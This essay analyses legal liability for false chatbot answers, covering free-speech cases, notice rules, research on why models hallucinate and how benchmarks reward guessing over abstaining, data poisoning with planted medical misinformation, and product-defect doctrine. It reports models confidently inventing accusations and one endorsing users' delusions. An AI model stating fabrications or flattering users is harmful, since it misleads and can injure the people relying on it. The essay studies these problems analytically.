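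The first court to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech did not decide the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that a chatbot had caused her 14-year-old son to kill himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, a ruling that AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticizes. She did let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. The free-speech group FIRE supported an immediate appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warns that without constitutional protection, the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people, and private litigants could force developers to remove views they dislike.

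*The Listener's First Amendment* reports that the case settled in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. Lyons (2026) argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that many chatbot outputs are protected and that courts should say so. OpenAI has raised the same defence against a widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. She replies that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

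Critics of this view include Bhardwaj (2026), who argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that American courts should hold the companies accountable for harm their chatbots cause. Jack Balkin, whose work with Ian Ayres rejects free-speech protection for a program's supposed state of mind, has also argued that AI output should be treated more like advertising. Advertising gets less protection partly because advertisers can easily check facts about their own products, and partly because the profit motive keeps them advertising even when they are regulated. The profit motive applies both to Air Canada's chatbot, which described the airline's own fares, and to a chatbot's answer about an unrelated roofer, but only Air Canada could easily check the facts.

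The debate over whether AI output is protected speech matters less for defamation than its intensity suggests, because protected speech can still be libellous. Defenders of protection accept this, including Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, and AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*. The debate mainly affects how much fault a victim must prove. If a chatbot's answers are protected like a newspaper's, a governor must prove actual malice. If they are not, a state could in principle return to liability without fault. The outcome would make little difference to the roofing firm, because it is a private plaintiff.

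The remaining free-speech worry, which Henderson and colleagues share, is that companies afraid of lawsuits will withhold true answers about real people. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* raises the same worry and adds one about public figures. A reporter can take more care with a story about a private person than with one about a senator. Volokh doubted in 2023 that software could reliably make this distinction, so precautions meant to protect private people might also soften answers about senators. Current models can surely tell a senator from a roofer, although lawyers often disagree about people in between. Volokh also fears that start-ups may be unable to buy insurance or survive a long lawsuit, even one they eventually win.

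Volokh considers allowing negligent-design claims only for physical injury and property damage, on the ground that these are worse than a damaged reputation. He also quotes Justice Byron White's contrary remark that other businesses "must pay for the damage they cause as a cost of doing business". He calls the question a hard call and leaves it open. The case for limiting liability is strongest for errors that a company could not have known about, so several writers would make the company liable only after someone has warned it of the error.

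### Liability after notice

Under a notice rule, a company owes nothing for the first false answer but must act once someone tells it that the answer is false. Lidsky and Daves would apply this rule to developers that warn users about invented claims and keep records of searches for a limited time to help victims prove harm. These developers would count as distributors, like bookshops. A warning would therefore help a developer qualify for a milder rule, but would not excuse it altogether.

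The rule has precedents outside the book trade. In 1952 a California court allowed a claim against tavern owners who had left a libel on their lavatory wall after learning of it, though an Ohio court later rejected a similar claim. Volokh regards such cases as setting a minimum for AI companies' liability, because AI companies, unlike tavern owners, build the system that produces the libel.

The James Madison Institute article proposes that a notice include the exact prompt and output, an explanation of why the claim is false, and enough context to verify it. The roofing firm could supply all this in a page, with a screenshot and links to the attorney general's list of cases and the court's docket, because lawsuits leave public records. A roofer whom a chatbot falsely accuses of harassing customers would have no such records to cite, and the AI company would have to decide whom to believe.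 The article also doesn't specify how a company should confirm who is complaining, or whether it must remove the answer, attach a correction or change the model.

Starbuck's case shows why the contents of a notice matter. According to his complaint, he posted warnings to Google on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The complaint lists 22 false statements made between 14 August and 17 October. Four put him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and another described an invented incident in which he shot a man in the leg. The court had not seen the letters. If they named the riot claim, Google would find it hard to defend the four statements that repeated it. If they said only that its chatbots were defaming Starbuck, it is harder to argue that Google knew about the shooting claim, which its software had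 not yet produced.

Volokh proposes a filter that checks finished answers against a list of known falsehoods. This does not change the model. The model has no stored sentence about the lawsuit that an engineer could delete, and it writes each answer afresh, so it may keep producing the accusation in new words. A filter that searches for "sued by the attorney general" will miss "faces state action over deceptive sales". A filter that compares meanings will catch that, but may miss "is under investigation by consumer-protection officials", which is a slightly different falsehood.

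If the company blocked any mention of legal trouble involving the firm, and the attorney general really did sue the firm next year, the chatbot would hide the lawsuit from homeowners. The company therefore needs to set a review date for each entry in the filter, or check the official record again whenever an entry blocks something. Volokh thinks that a company whose model can pass a bar exam should have to prove that it cannot do such filtering. He is not worried about users who deliberately evade the filter, because they will know that the result is unreliable.

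Suppose the false answer first appears in January, the firm hears of it by chance in June, and the company blocks it within a week. The firm may have lost 30 jobs, but under a pure notice rule it recovers nothing, because the company did all that the rule required. The records that Lidsky and Daves propose could show how many homeowners saw the answer, but the firm would still recover nothing, because a distributor isn't liable for what it passed on before it knew. Volokh's separate claim for negligent design could cover those jobs, but it would bring back the uncertainty about juries that the notice rule was meant to remove.

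A company could also use search records to find which accounts received the false answer and send them a correction, which might reach a homeowner before they sign a contract with another roofer.

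## Whether falsehoods come from the data or from training and decoding

A company can block a false answer without knowing the cause, but the bad-inputs defence works only if the source material was to blame. The best-known research on the causes comes mostly from OpenAI, a defendant in suits over its models' answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true. They published a revised version with new experiments in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). There is some reason to trust the argument, since it makes it harder for OpenAI to blame its data.

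### Errors from error-free text

Even if a developer removed every false sentence from the training text, pre-training would still teach the model to write new sentences that resemble the old ones, and some of those would be about things the text doesn't cover. For example, people write a date after "was born on", so the model learns to do the same. If the text never gives a particular person's birthday, the model has learned to write a date there but not which date is correct.

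The paper uses Kalai's own birthday as its example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn.

Their proof links writing statements to marking them. Imagine a test that mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of random false ones, and asks the candidate to mark each as true or false. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The researchers treat a statement as marked true if its probability is higher than 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. They then prove that a model that marks badly must also write badly:

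*error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in marking − V/E − δ*

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ (delta), measures a kind of miscalibration, the gap between how often the model produces the statements it marks true and how often they occur in the training text. If the two differ, the model could predict the text better by scaling those probabilities up or down, so pre-training tends to push δ towards zero.

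Birthdays are a good way to check the formula. Suppose the model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date's probability is just below that, so the model marks them all false. Half the test items are true, so its error rate on the test is 50%. V/E is 1/364, and δ is zero because the model marks nothing true. The formula then gives a minimum error rate in writing of 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate in writing is 364/365, also 99.7%.

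The formula is less useful for a yes-or-no question such as "Is the attorney general suing this firm?", which has one right answer and one wrong one. V/E is then 1, and the minimum error rate for an uninformed model drops to zero. The paper has a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions. But an invented lawsuit usually comes with a court, a date and a list of accusations, and each of these again has far more wrong answers than right ones.

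Finished products don't have to make these errors. A model that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database. The theorem implies only that such systems no longer predict text as pre-training teaches. Kalai and colleagues therefore call errors inevitable only for base models.

### Facts that the text mentions once

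A model can learn spelling patterns from examples and apply them to rare words, but birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate that a base model's error rate will be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

The idea comes from Alan Turing, who found a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. Suppose the text contains 100 statements of birthdays, of which 80 concern celebrities who come up repeatedly and 20 concern people who each come up once, perhaps in an obituary. Because a fifth of the statements concern people who appear only once, about a fifth of the next birthdays will probably belong to people who haven't appeared at all. A base model also produces dates for people whose birthdays weren't in the text.

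In its summary, the paper states that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% wrong. This rounds the theorem, which subtracts δ (a measure of miscalibration), 2 divided by the number of possible wrong answers, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum is about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million. The rounding matters little if the text contains about 100 million examples of the kind of fact in question.

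More training text does not necessarily solve the problem. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the bound is uninformative once the training text is large enough, but that adding an assumption about how often facts occur removes this limitation.

Kalai and colleagues admit that their theory doesn't explain every fabrication. Authors and libraries mention a published article many times, yet models are notorious for making up references. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database would. A model could therefore invent claims even about a well-documented firm.

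A small roofing firm is closer to the obituary case. It may appear on its own website, in a licence register and in a few reviews, but hardly any page will mention that nobody is suing it. The training text will still contain plenty of sentences about lawsuits against other roofers.

### Tests that reward an answer over a blank

Post-training gives the developer a chance to replace such answers with abstentions. Kalai and colleagues think the industry's tests discourage this. They examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance might earn 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors earns 5 or 6.

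Students who lose no points for wrong answers should never leave a blank, and the same is true of a model. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and the model's answer is 70% likely to be right. With no penalty for errors, answering earns 0.7 points on average, and it would still beat abstaining if the answer were only 1% likely to be right. If each error loses 3 points, the average becomes 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, and the model should abstain.

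With a penalty of L points for a wrong answer, an answer is worth giving only if its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). That is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. The 2025 paper mistakenly pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, although its own formula gives 3, and the *Nature* version has the correct number. With a penalty of 2, the answer in the example above would score +0.1 on average, so the model should give it.

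*Answer or Abstain* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for yes-or-no questions that a learner may decline to answer. When declining earns at least half a mark, a learner that never answers wrongly can achieve the best possible worst-case result.

A test that doesn't penalize wrong answers can rank a model higher even if it states more falsehoods. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was more accurate than its GPT-5-mini, answering 20.6% correctly versus 16.0%. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most questions. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, GPT-5-mini would average −0.05 per question and o4-mini −0.56.

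Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question, so that a model can adjust. They tried this on four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With a stated penalty of 3 points per error, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering nothing.

They also tested a simple precaution in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The published scores imply that this cut GPT-5's error rate from about 44% to 14% and its accuracy from 49% to 42%. A developer that cared only about the accuracy ranking would leave it out.

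This part of the account spreads the blame across the whole industry, which suits OpenAI better than the mathematics does. Leaderboards put pressure on developers, but each developer decides how much weight to give them and whether to release its highest-scoring model.

### Objections and later experiments

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, think that falsehoods come from how language models work rather than from the scoring rules. In their view, a model can only continue text, and its probabilities reflect how common a wording is, not whether it is true. Better tests might then reduce invented claims but could not remove the cause. They argue that only an outside checker can do that. Their checker, the Licensing Oracle, compares answers with a structured set of facts and blocks those that don't match. They report that it prevented every false answer in their experiments.

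They are right that an outside checker helps, at least where someone has compiled the facts. Their claim that a model cannot withhold an answer is weaker, because "I don't know" is also a continuation of text that training can make more likely. They accept that models can learn abstention as a pattern, but deny that a model contains anything that indicates when to abstain.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions and measured how strongly each model favoured answering before it produced any words. This measure distinguished the two kinds of question better than chance in every model, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. A small added program that read signals from a few of the model's components chose correctly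 between answering and abstaining about 12 percentage points more often.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the fairer criticism that Kalai and colleagues offer two explanations for falsehoods without an experiment to tell them apart. The model may lack the fact, or training may have rewarded it for answering anyway.

Questions about things that don't exist help separate the effects of data from those of training and decoding, since no model can have learned the answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 made-up species names, with the option to reply "NA". About a third of the replies classified the species as if it existed. The rate was 0.5% for OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano and 92% for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. No page could have misled a model about these species, so the differences must come mainly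 from how the developers built and trained the models.

Post-training can make models state falsehoods with more confidence. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five open base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions, counting the wrong answers to which each model gave a probability of at least 95%. The base models each made between 38 and 104 such errors, and the post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. The chat format caused part of the increase, but three post-trained models given the same plain prompts as their base versions still made 4 to 14 times as many such errors. Changing the training method to limit the model's confidence cut these errors by up to 35% compared with the standard method. The models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and a leading developer may do better.

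Stating the penalty in the question has had mixed results too. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. Adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. When forced to answer everything, these models were right on 35% to 61% of the questions, so they must have withheld many correct answers when they abstained on 91%. The leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, so model size may partly explain the weakness.

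Moon's result shows that a deployer has some control over invented claims, since adding one instruction can make a model abstain far more often. The control is crude, though, and a home-repair website that used it might get a chatbot that declines to answer ordinary questions about gutters.

### What decoding adds

Decoding can produce a false statement even when the model gives the true one a higher probability. Suppose a model must state whether a roofing firm faces a lawsuit, and the firm does not. The model assigns 70% to "no lawsuit" and 30% to "lawsuit". If the decoding procedure always picks the likelier option, the falsehood never appears. If it samples at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, the falsehood appears 30% of the time.

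At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of the falsehood is 0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 15.5%. At 2, it is √0.3 / (√0.7 + √0.3), or about 40%. If 400 homeowners a year asked, the number who read about an invented lawsuit would be 0 if the model always output the most likely option, 62 at a temperature of 0.5, 120 at 1 and 158 at 2. For this firm, whoever set the temperature had a large effect on the damage.

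The effect reverses if the model leans the wrong way. The last column below assumes a model that gives "lawsuit" 60%.

| Decoding setting | Falsehood appears if the model gives it 30% | Falsehood appears if the model gives it 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Always the likelier option | 0% | 100% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 15.5% | 69% |
| Temperature 1 | 30% | 60% |
| Temperature 2 | 40% | 55% |

A low temperature reduces falsehoods only when the model's most probable answer is true. Once the text includes the word "lawsuit", the most likely continuation at any temperature is a court and a list of accusations.

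Huang and colleagues tested how often confident errors come from unlucky sampling. They repeated each question that had produced such an error ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and the post-trained models kept giving the same false answer to 68.4% of them. Random sampling could not have caused the original errors, because the models had always chosen the most likely next word. Five safeguards applied during answering, including a check for consistency between samples, removed at most about 8% of the errors when the model had to keep nearly all of its correct answers.

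This seems to conflict with the success of the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried. The results probably differ because Huang and colleagues counted only errors of at least 95% confidence, which a model repeats, while Kalai and colleagues counted all errors, including unstable ones like the three different birthdays DeepSeek gave. A consistency check is good at removing answers that change each time, but it is nearly useless against a falsehood that the model produces every time.

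### Where the data is at fault

Errors in training text lead models to state more falsehoods, as Kalai and colleagues accept. They assumed error-free text to find a minimum error rate, and they cite evidence that models repeat mistakes from real training data.

A study by Alber and colleagues (2025) in *Nature Medicine* found that replacing 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to produce harmful medical errors. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a developer that relied on those tests wouldn't have noticed. This is the best evidence for the defence that bad inputs are to blame, but it concerns text that somebody planted on purpose, and it also gives developers a reason to be careful about what they collect.

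People also write false things they believe. TruthfulQA (2022) asked models questions that invite common misconceptions. The best model was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse, presumably because they had learned the misconceptions better. Those models are long out of date, and post-training has since reduced errors of this kind. Developers can therefore correct some of the falsehoods a model has learned from its training data.

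Satire is harder to classify. In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, advised people to eat a small rock every day and to put glue in pizza sauce. The rocks came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* and the glue from an old joke on the forum Reddit. This looks like variant (a) because the source sentences were false, but the writers had done nothing wrong, and their readers knew they were joking. Google's system had used a humour site as a source of medical advice, and only Google could have prevented this.

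Propaganda sites intend to mislead. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network called Pravda in 33% of its tests. Academic researchers later reported a rate of about 5% in the *Misinformation Review*, a Harvard journal, and traced the problem mostly to narrow subjects on which reliable pages were scarce. The rates probably differ largely because of the choice of questions. A small roofer is also a narrow subject, and there might be no reliable page to contradict a competitor's false one about the firm.

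When a model uses retrieval, its answer can be false even if every page it retrieves is true. A search for a name returns pages about everyone who has it, and the software gives them all to the model. Unless something in that text distinguishes the people, the model will most likely summarize them as one person. The Bing answer that combined accurate pages about Jeffery Battle and the convicted Jeffrey Battle fits this pattern. To avoid the error, the software needed to compare a date of birth or a profession before merging the pages.

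One AI Overview made a similar error with dates when it gave a finishing time for the 2026 Oscars that its source had reported for the 2025 ceremony. This is an example of variant (c), because the source page was accurate but described a different year.

### How often answers are false or unsupported

Error rates vary widely with the questions and with what counts as an error. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult questions about obscure facts, the published scores imply that the four leading models answered between about 28% and 47% of the questions wrongly without any special precautions.

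In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) report the largest recent measurement of a product that ordinary people use. They ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got an AI Overview for 7,583 of them. Software split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages Google cited. Human reviewers agreed with the software on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

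| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| In none of the cited pages | 7.0% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0% after rounding. About 58% of the summaries contained at least one unsupported claim, which isn't surprising since a typical summary makes a dozen claims. About 5% of claims in health summaries were unsupported, which is better than average.

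The 11% is probably too high, because the software could not read cited pages on social media and video sites, and some weather pages had changed by the time it fetched them. If the social media and video pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

A claim that appears in no cited page may still be true, and a false accusation copied faithfully from a false page, as in variant (a), would count as clearly supported. In the Oscars example, the researchers also classed last year's finishing time as vague support. The study is therefore best at catching variant (d), and can miss (a) and (c) altogether.

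It found that the sites Google cited were, on average, more credible than the full first page of ordinary results, though not more credible than the top three. Source quality and accuracy were largely independent, so choosing better pages would not by itself remove the unsupported claims. Some of the errors must arise when the model writes the summary, so the bad-inputs defence cannot account for all of them.

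Trending searches are mostly about sport and entertainment and rarely involve small businesses. The nearest figure for small businesses comes from a weaker source. Rijo (2026), in *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds*, reports that Empirank checked 182 businesses OpenAI had recommended. It found 24 incorrect claims and could not confirm another 479. Empirank is a vendor rather than an independent researcher, and its count doesn't show whether the errors came from bad pages or from the model.

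### Tracing an answer to its source

If the system uses retrieval, the best evidence is its log of the pages it fetched. Suppose the log includes a blog post that accuses the roofing firm. An engineer can ask the homeowner's question 100 times with the post and 100 times without it. If the lawsuit appears in 60 answers with the post and 2 without, the post caused nearly all of those 60. This test is reliable as long as the company kept the log and still has the same version of the model. The links beside an answer are weaker evidence, because readers can't tell from them which page, if any, a claim came from.

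Tracing a claim to the training text is harder. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches for word-for-word matches between an answer and the model's training text, and shows the matching documents within seconds. It works on the institute's own OLMo models because their training text is public. For most commercial models, only the developer could run such a search.

A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, and the OLMoTrace paper warns against reading it that way. Common phrases appear in many documents, and a model can restate a page without repeating any long phrase from it. In variant (a), a search might find the false accusation almost word for word, next to the firm's name. In variant (d), it might find "is suing over deceptive sales practices" in articles about other companies, and the firm's name on its own website. If no document contains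 both, the model probably combined them itself. That inference could be wrong if a document refers to the firm by an old trading name.

Influence estimates are meant to measure directly how much a training document contributed to a false claim. The ideal experiment would retrain the model without the suspect document and check whether the false claim disappeared, but that would be far too expensive for a large model. Researchers instead use the model's internal numbers to estimate how much its answer would have changed. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) applied this method to models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that a typical output did not depend on just a handful of documents.

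Chang and colleagues (2024) found that influence estimates were better than keyword search at finding passages that affect what a model produces, but worse at finding passages that state a fact. The page that contains an accusation may therefore differ from the pages that made the model produce it. An expert witness could use an influence estimate to show that a false page probably contributed, but using the estimate to divide damages would be rash.

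For the roofing firm, the evidence points to a different stage in each variant, whatever legal label a court gives the resulting defect.

| Variant | Stage that caused the falsehood | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) False web page | Source text, which training or retrieval then passed on | The author, by not publishing it; whoever chose the sources, by leaving it out |
| (b) Page about another firm | Retrieval and the writing of the answer, which merged two firms | Whoever built the search, by matching licence numbers or addresses; the developer, by training the model to keep similar names apart |
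| (c) Page out of date | Retrieval and the writing of the answer, which ignored the date, or training on text that has since gone stale | Whoever built the search, by checking dates; the publisher, by updating the page |
| (d) Invented claim | Pre-training, which left a gap; post-training, which favoured an answer over abstention; sometimes decoding | Mainly the developer; the deployer, by inviting abstention and checking citations |

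## Whether a false output is a manufacturing defect or a design defect

Under American product liability law, the rule a court applies to a falsehood depends on the kind of defect. Knowing which stage produced the falsehood doesn't settle that. A maker can be liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took care, whereas the victim of a design defect usually has to show that a safer design was worth having. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot's false answer is a manufacturing defect or a design defect.

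The roofing firm can mostly ignore this dispute, because product liability rarely covers lost business or a damaged reputation. The dispute matters a great deal to the homeowner who asked whether an old fibre-cement roof would bear a person's weight, was confidently told yes, and fell through.

### What the label changes

If the false yes is a manufacturing defect, the homeowner has to show that the answer departed from the intended design and caused the fall. The developer can't avoid liability by pointing to its tests and filters. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) explains why courts adopted this rule, using the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes in a customer's face because of a hairline crack. The bottler is better placed than the customer to find cracked bottles, and it can spread the loss over all its customers. The injured customer also has little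 hope of proving what went wrong at the plant.

These reasons apply fairly well to chatbots, since users know even less about how a model works than they do about glass. Desai, in *‘Strict liability’*, argues that strict liability for AI would shift risk from the public to the companies seeking to profit from it. Mark Geistfeld, who also teaches law at New York University, replies that this reasoning leaves out insurance. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, he thinks wider liability would make it substantially more expensive to compensate injured people through insurers.

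If the false yes is a design defect, the homeowner has more to prove. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) sets out the demanding form of the risk-utility test, which requires the victim to identify an alternative design that was safer, affordable and practical. Sharkey notes that few states have adopted the 1998 Restatement's strict requirement of an alternative design, though most courts weigh a design's risks against its benefits in some form. Geistfeld's NYU Law casebook, *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, adds that most courts now weigh them as part of a test of what consumers may expect.

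California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. Once a plaintiff shows that a product's design was a substantial factor in the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Yale law professor Ramakrishnan quotes the state's standard jury instruction in full in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*.

The homeowner may still need an expert to explain how a different design would have changed one answer, and proving a claim over a broken leg might cost more than the claim is worth. Ramakrishnan expects experts to be hard to find. Many people at the leading independent testing organizations used to work for AI companies and may still own shares in them. The organizations also depend on the companies for access to their models.

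### Every copy is the same

The usual view is that false answers come from the model's design. A developer trains one model and serves it to everyone, and copying software rarely introduces errors, unlike blowing glass or welding axles. If a model wrongly approves one roof in 10,000, every customer has a model that does so. In Ledesma's case, an inspector could have compared the broken part with Ford's specifications for the truck's axle, but no AI developer has a specification that lists the correct reply to every question. The false approval comes from choices about training data, decoding, and how much to reward answering over abstaining.

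Ramakrishnan objects that a model's weights are "discovered rather than designed", because pre-training is an automated search by trial and error. Sometimes a design choice is easy to identify, as when a developer's standing instructions are to please the user and the model then endorses the user's delusions. But a developer may give faultless instructions and still release a model with a harmful tendency that it missed because it tested too little. Asking jurors about "an alternative design" is then a roundabout way of asking how much testing the developer should have done.

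Bryan Choi, another law professor, had similarly criticized product liability for concentrating on the finished system and neglecting the people who built it. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, answers that a victim can cite any of the developer's choices, from cleaning the data to testing the model. That is true, but where the law requires an alternative design, the homeowner can't just cite poor testing and must also describe something different that the developer could have released.

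This is often possible, at least for false answers. A homeowner's lawyer could point to the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried on GPT-5, because they measured both its benefits and its drawbacks.

### Each answer as a separate unit

The rival view treats a false answer as a manufacturing defect, like a crack in a bottle. Nearly all of a bottler's bottles are sound, but a customer injured by a cracked one has a strict liability claim. Similarly, two homeowners can ask a chatbot the same question on the same day, and one gets a proper warning while the other gets a false yes. If the developer intended the chatbot to answer truthfully, the false yes departs from its design much as the cracked bottle departs from the bottler's.

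This would help victims considerably, but it depends on a loose idea of what the developer intended. Unlike a bottler's drawings, which describe every bottle, a developer's plans describe a method of producing answers, which often includes choosing words partly at random. The developer knows that this method will sometimes produce falsehoods, so the false yes is one of its expected results.

Huang and colleagues found that models tend to repeat their confident errors, so many false answers also aren't random. Suppose the homeowner's expert asks about the fibre-cement roof 100 times. If the answer is yes every time, everyone who asks gets the same bad advice, which is hard to see as anything but a design fault. If the answer is yes only once, the comparison with a bottle is more convincing. Even then, the 1% rate results from training and decoding choices, and a different design would have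 changed it.

A victim does not always have to prove whether a defect lies in manufacturing or design. According to Ramakrishnan, many states follow the 1998 Restatement in letting a jury infer a defect from a clear malfunction. A driver whose brakes fail on the way home from the dealer, for example, need not prove whether the fault lay in their design or their fitting. This rule applies to a false answer only if the answer counts as a malfunction. A Jotwell review of an article on the history of product liability describes malfunctions as cases in which consumers have clear and settled expectations of how a product performs. A calculator that adds two and two and gets five plainly malfunctions, but it is less clear that people have settled expectations about a chatbot's assessment of a roof it has not inspected.

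### False data as a contaminated ingredient

A soup company is strictly liable if it unknowingly uses spoiled tomatoes and its customers fall ill. Some false answers come from similarly bad training text, like the medical misinformation that Alber and colleagues planted. Such text affects every copy of the model, but that doesn't rule out a manufacturing defect, because a production fault can spoil a whole batch.

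Bad training text resembles a manufacturing defect only if the developer's plans excluded it. Suppose a developer's rules bar satire from its training data, but a software error lets in *The Onion*'s advice to eat rocks. The resulting model departs from its intended design. If the developer instead meant to collect everything on the web, including satire, the model was trained as planned, and the fault lies in the design decision to use unchecked text.

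Taken literally, this distinction would favor the less careful developer. A developer with exacting written standards for its data would be strictly liable whenever data that violated them got through, while one with no standards would face only a design claim, which is harder to prove.

Even at its best, the contamination theory helps only in variant (a), because in the other three nobody supplied a false page.

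### A fault in one release

Some false answers come from manufacturing defects. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three overlapping bugs had degraded its Claude models' answers in August and early September. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for a different configuration, affecting 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English questions. The third, in software that prepares the model's code for Google's chips, could drop the most likely next word from the list of candidates.

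These were departures from a specification, because Anthropic meant the same model to give equally good answers on every kind of chip. If the missing word had been the "not" in "this roof will not bear your weight", an injured homeowner would have had a good argument for strict liability. The same argument would apply if a developer released the wrong version of a model or accidentally left a safety filter switched off.

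The homeowner would also have to show that the bug affected this particular answer, and only the company's records could establish which server produced it. Anthropic's published account would be the natural starting point, which gives companies a reason not to write such accounts. Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Michael Celone and five colleagues. A company has to find the root cause of an incident to fix it, but the resulting document gives plaintiffs evidence of fault and defective design. Celone and colleagues expect companies to respond by investigating less formally, which leaves engineers and boards with less information about what went wrong.

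### A risk-utility calculation

When a false answer arises from a chatbot's design, whether the design is defective depends on comparing costs and benefits. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives 10 million answers a year, and one in 10,000 is false and causes harm, with an average loss of $500. Those 1,000 answers cause $500,000 in losses. Checking each answer against its sources would cost $20,000 a year and prevent 80% of the losses, or $400,000. Because the check would prevent far more harm than it would cost, the chatbot is defective without it.

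Now suppose the check also suppresses 500,000 good answers, each worth $1 to the person who asked. The check's full cost rises to $520,000, which exceeds the $400,000 it saves, and leaving it out is no longer a defect. The break-even point is 380,000 suppressed answers, or 3.8% of the total.

The victim could still win by proposing a different check. A narrower one might examine only answers about health, physical safety and accusations against named people. Suppose it costs the same to run, prevents 60% of the harm and suppresses 50,000 good answers.

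| Alternative design | Harm prevented | Running cost | Good answers lost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad check that suppresses no good answers | $400,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $380,000 |
| Broad check that suppresses 500,000 | $400,000 | $20,000 | $500,000 | −$120,000 |
| Narrow check that suppresses 50,000 | $300,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $230,000 |

The narrow check passes the test, so the chatbot is defective without it, even though the broad check fails. A victim needs only one alternative that was worth adopting, but it must be one that would have protected them. If the narrow check would have missed the false yes about the roof, the homeowner can't base a claim on that check.

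Average losses can also be misleading. If one of the 1,000 harmful answers causes a death, and jurors value that life at $10 million, the total loss is about $10.5 million. The broad check would then be expected to prevent about $8.4 million of harm, which would make it worth having even if it suppressed 500,000 good answers.

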